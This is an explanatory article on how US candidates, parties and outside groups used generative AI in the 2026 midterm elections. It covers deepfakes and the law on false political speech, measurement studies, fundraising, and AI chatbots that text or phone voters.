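# Using AI to help candidates in US midterm elections: benefits, deepfakes and rules

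## Candidates, campaign groups and what generative AI can do

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot or video generator, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The term became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and political campaigns soon tried the new tools. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee published an attack ad made entirely of AI images that showed a grim future under a re-elected Joe Biden. By the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates, parties and independent groups were using generative AI to write, raise money, talk with voters and make advertisements. Some were also using it to depict opponents saying things they had never said.

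A midterm is a congressional election halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the results decide which party controls each chamber, according to USAFacts' *Midterm election definition*. Most states elect a governor on the same day. Without a presidential race, a midterm consists of several hundred separate contests, and many candidates have small staffs and little money for professional writers or film crews.

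### Who campaigns, and who answers for the message

A candidate campaigns through a candidate committee, which raises and spends money in the candidate's name. The candidate controls what the committee publishes and has to take public responsibility for it, partly for financial reasons. Shortly before an election, stations must sell candidates airtime at the lowest rate they charge anyone for the same class and amount of time. Under the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*, federal candidates who mention an opponent in an ad lose that rate unless the ad states that they approved it. A television ad must end with the candidate's picture and a readable statement of approval, on screen for at least four seconds. In a radio ad, the candidate must speak the approval.

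Party committees campaign for all the party's candidates. Until June 2026, federal law capped what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates, for example on a television ad it had consulted them about. The Supreme Court struck down those caps by 6 votes to 3, as Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes down campaign finance restrictions* reported. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, summarized the ruling in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). According to that summary, the majority held that only preventing corruption, in the narrow sense of money exchanged for official acts, can justify limits on campaign money. A party can now spend without limit on messages it plans with a candidate.

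An outside group is an organisation, such as a super PAC, that spends money on an election independently of the candidate. It too may spend without limit, as long as the spending is independent. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly calls for a federal candidate's election or defeat and that the spender has not coordinated with a candidate, a party or their agents. The group controls the message and is responsible for it. An example in the FEC's *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024) is a television ad whose disclaimer gives the sponsor's phone number, states that no candidate authorised the ad, and names the sponsor as responsible for the content.

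The independence of these groups is disputed. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter enforcement, argues in *The Illusion of Independence* (2023) that outside groups have routinely broken federal law by coordinating with campaigns since 2010. Even if every group followed the rules, a candidate could still benefit from a fake video of an opponent without having approved it, paid for it or seen it.

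### What the tools can do for a campaign

Candidates and campaign groups can use generative AI for much the same work. It can condense an opponent's votes, speeches and press coverage into a briefing. It can draft speeches, emails and social media posts and translate them for voters who speak another language. Fundraisers can use it to write many versions of an appeal, each aimed at a different type of donor. Chatbots can hold text or phone conversations with voters that would otherwise need a volunteer, which is known as AI canvassing. Generative AI can also produce pictures, voice-overs and whole video scenes for ads without a camera crew.

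Much of this is invisible to the public, and the cases that do surface are often mundane. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes a congressional candidate who used AI to lay different scenes over a video ad in the 2024 cycle, and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

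### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A clear example is the recorded phone call of January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. "AI ad" is a broader term for any political ad made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it contains a deepfake.

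Open parody is a borderline case under the definition. In 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a congressman seeking the Democratic nomination for governor of New Jersey, ran a television ad that used AI to show him as a shirtless boxer sparring with Donald Trump. Read literally, the definition covers the ad because the bout never took place, but nobody would mistake it for a recording. Many state laws make this distinction by covering only "materially deceptive" content, meaning content likely to give a reasonable viewer a false belief about what a person said or did.

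Cartoon imagery is less deceptive than realistic deepfakes. In Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, the winner, Prabowo Subianto, appeared as a lovable AI-generated cartoon. Critics accuse Prabowo, a former general, of human rights abuses. The cartoon may have softened his image, but it was not presented as a record of real events.

Ordinary editing, such as using AI to sharpen a picture or clean up the sound, doesn't change what the person in a recording said. A campaign that does this deceives no one. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected to a federal proposal on AI in broadcast ads because it would have required campaigns to disclose even these edits.

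Old-fashioned editing can deceive very well without AI. In 2024 someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris, then vice president, so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, who then appeared to predict his rival's victory. Researchers call such clips "cheap fakes". Both examples come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It also describes a California candidate with laryngitis who used AI openly, typing his remarks at meet-and-greets for a clone of his own voice to read out.

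### Why the law protects false campaign claims

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges normally apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to prove that the law is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court has long placed political speech at the core of the amendment. Commercial speech, which proposes a sale or concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and audience, gets a milder test, and false commercial speech gets almost no protection. Federal regulators could therefore order companies to stop advertising bogus cures during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they have no comparable power over a candidate who misstates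 an opponent's voting record.

The reason is that officials who could punish false political claims would be ruling on claims about themselves and their rivals, and speakers who feared making a mistake would hold back true statements. The leading modern case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerned a man who lied about having received the Medal of Honor. Six justices agreed that the law against such lies was unconstitutional. Four of them reasoned that falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment, and that otherwise the government could draw up an endless list of punishable falsehoods. They preferred to counter false speech with true speech, according to the summary in U.S. Courts' *Holding*.

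The other two justices in the majority were more cautious, and suggested that a law might survive if it targeted lies likely to cause a specific harm. That is the main opening for a ban on political deepfakes, though a narrow one. The Congressional Research Service's *False Speech and the First Amendment* (2022) notes that several lower courts have struck down state laws against false campaign statements. A federal appeals court rejected Ohio's law in 2016 because it covered trivial errors and people who merely passed on what others had said. Defenders of new laws reply that a correction works only if it reaches the same voters before they vote, which a convincing fake released on the last weekend might prevent.

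Legal protection for political speech has limits. A politician can sue for defamation, but must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Federal law also forbids lies about who is eligible to vote and false claims to be acting for a candidate. Courts tend to be more lenient toward disclosure rules for advertisers than toward bans on their speech, which is one reason so many proposals on AI ads involve labels.

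### Why stations have to run candidates' ads

Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives broadcasters "no power of censorship" over material that legally qualified candidates put on the air. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this rule in 1959, in a case about A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate in North Dakota who had accused a farmers' organisation on television of plotting to set up a Soviet there. The organisation sued the station. The Court held that the station could not have cut the passage, however defamatory, and so could not be liable for it.

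Justice Hugo Black reasoned that stations with the power to cut material would remove anything even slightly risky, because deciding what is libellous is hard even for courts and stations would have to do it in the middle of a campaign. He added that a station that favoured one candidate could censor the opponent and claim to be acting out of caution, and no court could correct this right before election day. Four justices dissented on liability but agreed that the station had no right to edit.

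Because of the rule, stations still air ads they would rather not carry. In 2024 the Detroit station WDIV aired anti-abortion ads with pictures of aborted fetuses because Randall Terry, the Constitution Party's nominee for president, was on the Michigan ballot, as ClickOnDetroit explained in *TV stations can't censor or refuse to air political ads* (2024). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone calls, can revoke the licence of a station that refuses to sell time to a qualified candidate, according to *No, media cannot censor candidate campaign ads*, a response to similar complaints by the Arizona station 12 News.

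According to the Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* and related posts, the duty to run candidates' ads uncensored binds over-the-air stations and local cable companies, but not cable networks or websites. There are rare exceptions, such as an ad that would itself break federal criminal law. The duty does not cover ads from outside groups, and a station may be liable if it airs a defamatory one. So when a candidate buys time for a deepfake of an opponent, a local station generally has to run it unaltered, but it can reject the same video from a super PAC, and its lawyers may well advise it to.

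### What people feared in 2024, and what happened

The 2024 presidential election was the first in which almost anyone could generate a convincing image or voice. Experts predicted a large number of deepfakes, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Six weeks before the vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would be used to spread misleading information.

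AI-generated deception did not flood the 2024 campaign. Tuquero's (2024) review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *'Not the AI election'*, found that the falsehoods that travelled furthest were mostly old-fashioned: text posts, pictures out of context, and prominent people repeating untrue things in speeches. The fake Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide list for that year and judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. They estimated that each of the other 39 could have been done without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes outnumbered AI content in US election misinformation by seven to one.

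One explanation is that false claims were never scarce. People look for claims that suit what they already believe, and a crude fake serves that purpose as well as a polished one. Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that campaigns find it hard to change votes by any means, citing an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections.

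Brennen and colleagues think the confident verdicts go too far. They spent months building an archive of AI in political messages and found 71 examples, partly because the platforms were so hard to search. Meta and Google label political ads that contain AI content, but the data researchers can download omits the label, so the team had to check the ads by eye. Consultants volunteered very little information. The team's objection also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's even split, because cases that journalists noticed are weak evidence about the ones they missed.

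Nothing suggests AI decided the 2024 presidential race, which thousands of reporters and fact-checkers were watching, but the evidence on county and state races is too thin to say much. Precautions may also have helped. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The 2024 result doesn't settle what better tools will do. Simon and Altay, sceptics on the whole, expect polished fakes to replace some of the crude ones as they become easier to make, but leave open whether voters will find them more convincing.

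Deepfakes can also help politicians who have never made one, by making it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. In 2024, Donald Trump said that a real crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, also blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

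Experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, with about 15,000 participants in all, suggest that politicians can regain some support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. When people read a written account of a real politician's scandal, this tactic won back more support than an apology or silence did. It worked less well when they had watched the scandal on video. The researchers first released these results in 2023, before realistic video generators were in wide use.

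## Writing, fundraising and design in ordinary campaigns

Campaign staff use generative AI mainly for office work that voters never see. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. When asked where AI had helped them most, 38% chose drafting proposals and other internal documents, and 37% chose summarising large amounts of research, news or transcripts. Only 20% chose emails, texts and fundraising appeals, down from 26%.

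A smaller survey in May 2026, by the newsletter Anchor Change, had similar results. Of 68 campaign professionals, 63% used AI daily, mostly for research, news monitoring and drafting. The exact percentages in both surveys aren't very reliable. The AAPC found that 45% of Democratic consultants used Anthropic's Claude, while Anchor Change put the figure for Democrats at 82% only two months later. Both also surveyed political professionals, whereas many candidates for a state legislature have no consultant.

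### How the routine work goes

A fundraising email usually starts with something in the news and ends with a request for a small donation. A staff member gives a chatbot the news item, the candidate's position and a few past emails that raised money, asks for several drafts, then corrects and shortens the best one. Specialised products such as Quiller combine these steps for campaigns. Campaigns can draft speeches and ad scripts in much the same way. Failing to disclose the use of AI can bring bad publicity. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York drew criticism when it emerged that AI had helped write his housing plan (Blackburn and Fox, 2025, *New Jersey's new and controversial frontier in campaign advertising*).

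Opposition research suits AI better, because it involves reading a lot of long, dull material. Staff load votes, interviews and press coverage into a model and ask it to find contradictions, unpopular positions or changes of mind. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic opposition-research group, used AI to vet about 250 Republican candidates, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, which summarises a New York Times report. Someone still has to check each finding against the original source, since a misreported vote can embarrass the campaign that publishes it. About two-thirds of the AAPC's survey respondents had run into problems with accuracy or reliability.

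Candidates also spend many hours phoning possible donors, which campaigns know as call time. Software can rank the list, collect public information about each person's past donations and suggest what to ask for. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the Republican committee for Senate races uses AI to find new small donors. On the Democratic side, the investor Higher Ground Labs says that DonorAtlas, a product it supported, saved more than 100 campaigns over 6,000 hours of staff time, or about 60 hours each. Its *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report* puts the total savings from all its supported tools at 21,000 hours and $16 million. That is about $760 per hour, so staff pay can't account for most of the $16 million. These savings are an investor's claims about its own projects.

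A campaign can paste a leaflet into an AI tool and get a Spanish or Vietnamese version within seconds, though a fluent speaker ought to read it before it goes out. Voter data needs more care. In Anchor Change's survey, 23% of respondents used AI to analyse it, and the newsletter warned that consumer versions of chatbots often train on what users type, while business versions do not. A third of respondents had no AI policy. The Democratic National Committee bars staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini, which an official told Axios works well with the committee's existing tools.

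In *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), the ad maker Trent Wisecup writes that AI has added hours to his week. He used to need about five minutes to write a script a client would approve. Now he has Gemini, which he trained on 125 of his old ads, grade each draft until it earns an A, and then asks Claude for a second opinion. On big projects he also tests the message on simulated voters. He believes these simulated panels rival the best focus groups he has sat in, but that is his own impression.

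### Video that flatters the candidate who pays for it

Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR, in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, that many candidates were using AI to promote themselves as well as to attack their opponents, and that it was unclear whether this would bring out voters.

Josh Gottheimer's boxing ad from the 2025 New Jersey governor's primary is the best-documented example. About 80% of it was AI-generated, according to Blackburn and Fox, and it had a small notice at the start. It showed Gottheimer boxing Trump, as a child boxer, and standing beside Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. Viewers had no easy way to tell whether the picture with the two former presidents was real, and the campaign did not answer when reporters asked which images were fake.

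AI saved Gottheimer a film shoot, but he still had to buy the airtime. NBC News reported a "multimillion-dollar" purchase, in a primary whose rules capped his campaign's spending at $8.7 million. He came fourth, although he far outspent the winner, Mikie Sherrill, on television. He might have come fourth with a conventional ad too, so one defeat in a six-way race can't show that the fake imagery caused his loss, as MediaPost's commentary *NJ Lesson For Campaign Commercials* suggests it may have.

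Outside groups can make flattering AI videos of candidates as easily as campaigns can. In 2026 a new group called VOTE released ads featuring an AI-generated version of Brad Cohen, a New Jersey candidate. Cohen's spokesperson said the campaign had no knowledge of the group or its motives, according to New Jersey Globe's *AI-generated Brad Cohen stars in new PAC's ads*.

### Why campaigns avoided AI in 2024, or hid it

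In the summer of 2024, New York Times reporters spoke to 23 technology companies and seven campaigns and found few campaigns buying AI products. Three companies said campaigns had agreed to buy only if the public would never find out. The article, which The Star reprinted as *The year of the AI election that wasn't*, attributes much of this caution to internal polls in both parties that showed voters distrusted the technology. One official said the poll results were even worse when campaigns used AI to make photos or videos of the candidate.

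*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) examined why campaigns held back from harmful uses of AI, drawing on 20 interviews with consultants, AI vendors and technology staff between October and December 2024, half of them before the election and half after. The main finding, as Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) described it in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), was that campaigns held back mostly by choice, because staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes. CDT's summary (2025) also credits AI companies' policies with helping to prevent misuse. A survey of consultants in spring 2025 by the AAPC Foundation (2025) found that reluctance to use AI tools came mostly from not knowing how to use them or not feeling comfortable with them.

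Fear of how voters would react fits both the secrecy that the vendors described and the exceptions, though people may flatter themselves a little when they explain their own restraint. The presidential candidates who put chatbot versions of themselves online in the 2024 race, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were long shots with little to lose. None won, but Jackson and Harper note that the chatbots got all three wide press coverage.

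By late 2025 Harper thought the belief in punishment was breaking down in both parties, and pointed to AI videos posted by Trump and the White House that some people, but not all, condemned. *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a June 2026 New York Times description of once-wary candidates rushing to adopt the tools. Democrats moved more slowly. In the AAPC survey, 49% of Democratic consultants used AI daily, compared with 64% of Republicans. Progressive groups received angry emails about AI, and unionised staff worried about their jobs.

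Campaigns became much more willing to use AI between 2024 and 2026, but not much more willing to disclose it. A few days before the midterms, the New York Times reported that many candidates using AI had not spoken about it publicly, as quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026). In Anchor Change's survey, only 12% of those who used AI for material aimed at voters always disclosed it. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the Times that voters who dislike AI don't want to know that their candidate's office drafts emails with it, so "you're just not going to see people bragging about it." A Pennsylvania voter who told two Democratic canvassers that AI was "terrible" did not know that an AI app would process his remarks for the campaign.

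### Measuring what campaigns don't disclose

Campaigns are so discreet about using AI that interviews can't show how much AI material reaches the public. Three University of Washington researchers, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), tried to measure it directly in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, state legislatures, governor, attorney general or mayor between 2023 and 2025, taking at most the top two finishers from each general election. They then collected text and pictures from the candidates' websites and X accounts, where these existed, and text from an archive of campaign emails.

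The researchers checked text with Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a passage as human, AI or mixed and scores it from 0 (no AI) to 1 (entirely AI). They counted mixed passages as AI. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each image was AI-made.

| Where the material appeared | Text flagged as AI | Images flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 7.5% of 12,206 samples | 10.5% of 464 |
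| X posts | 8.2% of 15,714 samples | 6.1% of 104,098 |
| Emails | 3.7% of 2,076 samples | not checked |
| All | 7.6% of 29,996 samples | 6.1% of 104,562 |

The 10.5% figure for website images does not apply to all candidates, because the team collected images only from those whose text it had already flagged.

The text figure is more reliable than the image figure. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite independent tests in which Pangram rarely mistook human writing for AI, though they are more cautious about X posts because those are short. For images, the team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 pictures that earlier researchers had labelled, half of them as AI. It agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time. Missed AI pictures made up 16.5% of the test set and false alarms 5.2%, so it missed about a third of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged about one in ten real ones. At that false alarm rate, it would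 have flagged about 10% of campaign photos even if none were AI-made, but it flagged only 6.1%. Its false alarm rate must therefore be lower on campaign photos, but nobody knows how much lower. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound on actual use, which isn't a safe assumption for images.

Detectors may also miss text that a person drafted and AI polished, or AI text that a person rewrote. One evaluation cited in the study found that they sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author, and campaigns ask AI tools to imitate the candidate. The study excluded all video, as well as text samples too short for Pangram, so it could not have detected a cloned voice or Gottheimer's boxing match. Using AI for research, donor lists and call scripts leaves no public trace to check.

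To compare candidates, the team scored how much of each one's material looked AI-made. It averaged the Pangram scores of a candidate's texts, with longer texts counting for more, and combined that average with the share of images flagged, in proportion to the number of texts and images. A candidate with 10 texts averaging 0.2 and 90 images, 9 of them flagged, would score 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.11. For candidates who post many pictures on X, the score therefore depends mostly on the image detector, which is the weaker of the two.

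Average scores rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House. In state senate races, the average rose from 0.055 to 0.089. The House average more than doubled, to 0.135, but only 12 House candidates ran in 2025, all in special elections. A steady rate of false alarms would inflate the scores equally in every year, so the upward trend is more believable than the levels. The data stop before the midterm year, when daily AI use among consultants rose sharply.

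Almost no one disclosed using AI. A search of the website text found one statement that AI had created some of the content, but it didn't specify which. Two of the researchers manually checked 505 X posts with images the detector had flagged and found no notice from the candidate or the platform. Some of those images probably didn't need one, because the detector also flagged images that weren't made with AI.

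### What spending reports and state laws add

The team also matched its list with campaign spending reports filed federally and in Massachusetts, Washington, Colorado and California, and found 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools and whose material it could check. The most common purchases were Prompt.io (18 candidates), which campaigns use to text voters, and Calltime AI (17), which they use for fundraising calls. Grammarly, the transcription service Otter and OpenAI followed. Only four candidates paid for tools that make images, audio or video. About half of the 129 had no flagged content, which makes sense if they were mostly buying help with phone lists and notes.

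Campaign spending reports include only part of what campaigns spend on AI. Free tools leave no record, candidates can lump software with other expenses, and a consultant's AI subscription appears as a consultant's fee. In the 2026 cycle, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). That is a small number next to the 74% of surveyed consultants who used ChatGPT.

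Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested whether state laws on AI in elections make a difference. In a simple comparison, states with such laws had slightly more AI content, perhaps because states that pass them differ in other ways. So the researchers compared each state's candidates before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes that affected all states in the same year. Across all offices, they found no effect distinguishable from zero. Federal candidates under a state law scored 0.035 lower (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.064 lower), while state and city candidates showed no clear difference.

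The federal result is weak because nearly all the federal candidates ran in 2024, so a before-and-after comparison relies on a few special elections. The researchers warn that the result doesn't show the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The lack of an overall effect is unsurprising, because most of these laws cover only deceptive content. A candidate's AI-written page on road repairs, for example, doesn't break any of them.

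### Does AI help candidates with little money?

In 2024, optimists predicted that AI would help campaigns that can't afford expensive consultants and staff compete on more equal terms, according to the Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. For that to happen, AI has to do useful work cheaply for small campaigns and help them more than it helps richer opponents.

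The most relevant evidence on cost comes from Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats in state legislative races. In July 2023 it sent two versions of a fundraising email for each of 16 campaigns, one written entirely by people and one drafted with Google's Bard. That autumn it repeated the comparison with ChatGPT, using 25 emails across four campaigns for the Virginia House. People reviewed and edited every AI draft. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reports that, per hour of work, the Bard emails raised 3.5 times as much as the ones written entirely by people, and the ChatGPT emails 4.4 times as much.

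These are the group's own figures, and they don't mean that donors gave four times as much. If both versions raised the same amount, cutting drafting time by about 71% would be enough to produce a ratio of 3.5. Tech for Campaigns later reported that its own AI tool cut drafting time by 34% on average with no loss of performance, according to *Democratic campaigns expand use of AI tools for outreach and fundraising*. If the amount raised was again the same, that is about 1.5 times as much money per hour.

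Patti Green, a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, raised $22.22 for each minute spent on fundraising emails with Quiller, compared with $8.33 without it, according to Higher Ground Labs. One campaign chosen by an investor is weak evidence, but the result points the same way as the Virginia trials. Higher Ground Labs also ran randomised trials of political ads, described in *AI and Political Ad Content*, and found that ads made with AI help did about as well as human-made ones and took fewer resources. These results support the modest claim that a campaign with two staff members can produce more at about the same quality. *The use of AI by election campaigns* (Foos, 2024) also concludes that generative AI already cuts campaigns' costs.

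There is much less evidence that poorer campaigns gain more than richer ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared a campaign that raised about $238,000 with one that raised about $20,000, and the richer one's AI score was about 4% higher. Challengers scored 0.014 points higher than incumbents, whose material contained about a fifth less detectable AI, but the researchers found no sign that money explained the gap. Challengers may lack the staff that officeholders have, or they may worry less about embarrassment. The score measures how much AI material a campaign published, not whether any of it won votes. This part of the analysis excluded mayoral candidates for lack of funding data, and some of the smallest campaigns have no website to examine.

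Money also buys better AI. In the AAPC survey, 61% of firms with more than 25 employees paid for business-grade or custom tools, compared with 14% of firms with five or fewer. A well-funded opponent can hire the larger firms and still outspend a small campaign on airtime. Faster writing may not remain an advantage in fundraising, where every campaign competes for the same inboxes. Small donors are already tiring of constant appeals, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Can AI Help Fundraisers Create Deeper Connections With Donors?*. Quiller's executives promise that AI will let campaigns send fewer and more personal emails, but a campaign that can write an appeal in a third of the time is also tempted to send more of them.

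## AI text conversations with voters in 2026

By late October 2026, the campaign of Ace Parsi, the Democratic candidate for West Virginia's 2nd congressional district, was using AI chatbots to text voters. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted his first bill in Congress to be a moratorium on new data centres. He said using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

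Parsi used the chatbot because he had built his campaign on listening. The Intelligencer's *Ace Parsi Wants To Represent All West Virginians* (2026) described him travelling the state in June to talk with Democrats, Republicans and independents. He could only be in one town at a time, and he saw the chatbot as another way to make people "feel seen and listened to".

### From the phone list to the stored reply

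For AI canvassing, campaigns usually add phone numbers and commercial data to voter registration records, then pick out the people they want to reach. In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, an outside group called Defend Our Courts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by texting more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

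The campaign then supplies the material the chatbot will use to answer voters. Clients of Convos, the vendor Defend Our Courts hired, provide biographies, policy positions and event details. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reported that for Taylor, Convos used her voting history, her positions and practical facts about the election. Vendors say they "train" the AI on these documents. This probably means the software gives the documents to an existing language model along with each voter's question, since building a new model for every candidate would cost far too much.

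The model gets written instructions on how to behave. Some campaigns want it mainly to answer questions and find out what voters care about, while others want it to change voters' minds.

Convos advises clients to open with a short text in which the chatbot introduces itself in one sentence and then asks a question. One of the Wisconsin messages included the question "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" and a note that a virtual assistant was ready to reply at any time before election day.

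Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's July 2026 report *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, however, Convos co-founder Andrew Missey described an arrangement in which the AI agent sends the opening texts itself.

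When a voter texts back a question, the model writes an answer to that specific question. Convos promises an answer within 30 seconds, in any language, and voters can text the same number again for the rest of the campaign.

The software also stores what voters write. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often, and campaigns can use what they learn about each voter to shape later messages.

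Finally, the campaign has to decide when a person should step in. A phone system from the previous election cycle shows one way to do this.

### "Ashley", the phone caller of 2023

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Harrisburg city councillor seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress, began using an AI caller named Ashley to phone likely primary voters in Pennsylvania. The startups that made it, Civox and Conversation Labs, said no campaign had used interactive AI calls before. Ashley answered questions about Daniels's platform, asked for volunteers and donations, and offered to put voters in touch with a person when it couldn't answer. Staff could read transcripts of the calls and follow up with voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* (2023).

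Ashley's makers gave it a robotic voice because people in their tests preferred it to more realistic ones. In a demonstration for the Associated Press, Ashley disclosed that it was AI and was recording the call. It described Daniels's positions on health care and education correctly, but also called Cheetos "health-conscious".

Some voters had long conversations with the AI, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone line. Daniels's spokesperson, Joe Bachman, said nothing could replace live conversations on the phone or at the door. Betsy Hoover of the investor Higher Ground Labs thought AI personalities would further damage trust in politics and advised campaigns to use AI only for back-office work that election cycle.

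Daniels lost the primary in April 2024. Civox had planned to grow quickly to tens of thousands of calls a day and then to at least 100,000, according to The Nation (2024). But in February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under robocall law, so a campaign needs consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The ruling may help explain why newer vendors such as Convos and Vector Political sell text conversations.

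### What campaigns gain

The main attraction is reaching people volunteers can't. CBS News reported that AI agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, but vendors' own figures suggest that few voters want one. In Wisconsin just over 10,000 people replied to the 1.1 million texts, or about 1%. Convos says this took less than three weeks, which works out at around 500 conversations a day. A well-organised team of volunteers could probably have managed that many, so the low reply rate limited the number of conversations.

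Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave NPR higher figures. He said 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean 0.5–2% of the people texted have a long conversation. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The 5–10% response rate could be consistent with that if many people received several texts, or if some responses were only requests to stop.

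Reaching voters in their own language is a more convincing benefit. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, and few campaigns could staff a phone bank to serve the significant refugee population in Daniels's district. But staff can't easily check the chatbot's messages to voters in languages they don't read.

Santalucia also says campaigns have never listened to voters on this scale. These replies can show which worries voters raise and how they describe them. But the replies are a poor substitute for a poll, because the 1% of people who answer an unexpected political text are unlikely to resemble the rest.

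Daniels argued that AI helps candidates without large donors because it makes contacting voters much cheaper. Neither the campaign nor Civox would disclose the price, but Civox said its calls cost much less than paid callers and more than ordinary robocalls.

Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, the group behind the fundraising email trials, doubts AI can fix a method people already hate. She told NPR that campaign texts used to work, until campaigns sent too many. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, gets up to five a day and can't tell who sends them. Apple now lets users filter such messages out of their main inbox. Convos hopes a back-and-forth conversation will hold people's attention better than a block of text with a link.

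Parsi lost to the Republican incumbent, Riley Moore, by 94,029 votes to 133,273 with 83% of the vote counted, according to News and Sentinel's *Moore bests Parsi in race for West Virginia’s 2nd District* (2026). That gave Parsi about 41% of the votes counted for the two men. In 2024 Moore had beaten a different Democrat by 71% to 29%, according to e-WV's *Riley Moore* (2025). The improvement of about 12 points is weak evidence of the texts' effect, because Parsi ran in a midterm instead of a presidential year and visited every county in the district several times. To measure how the conversations affect votes, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't receive them.

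### Objections, and what vendors answer

Several vendors train chatbots to sound like the candidate. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that communicating with voters through generative AI is unethical. He thinks a campaign should at least tell people immediately that they are talking to a persuasive bot, but he added that a disclaimer "defeats the purpose" of texting, which began as a way for people to reach each other. Peerly sells the older method, in which people send the texts, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

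Convos says it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Missey claims that some people reply more readily and text for longer when they know they are texting an AI, though he concedes that this evidence is anecdotal. Tom Carroll, the other co-founder, says personalised texting will work only if campaigns are open about it. However, Campaigns & Elections reported that Convos encouraged clients to disclose the AI in the opening text, but did not say it required this.

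Without a notice, a voter may never learn that AI wrote a message. A Californian who blogs at tombedor.dev suspected that AI had written political texts from "Emma". Her replies sometimes came quickly and sometimes took hours, which led the blogger to think that a person was still pressing send. Many campaigns are also reluctant to talk about their use of AI. Santalucia said this is because clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and nobody knows how the public will react.

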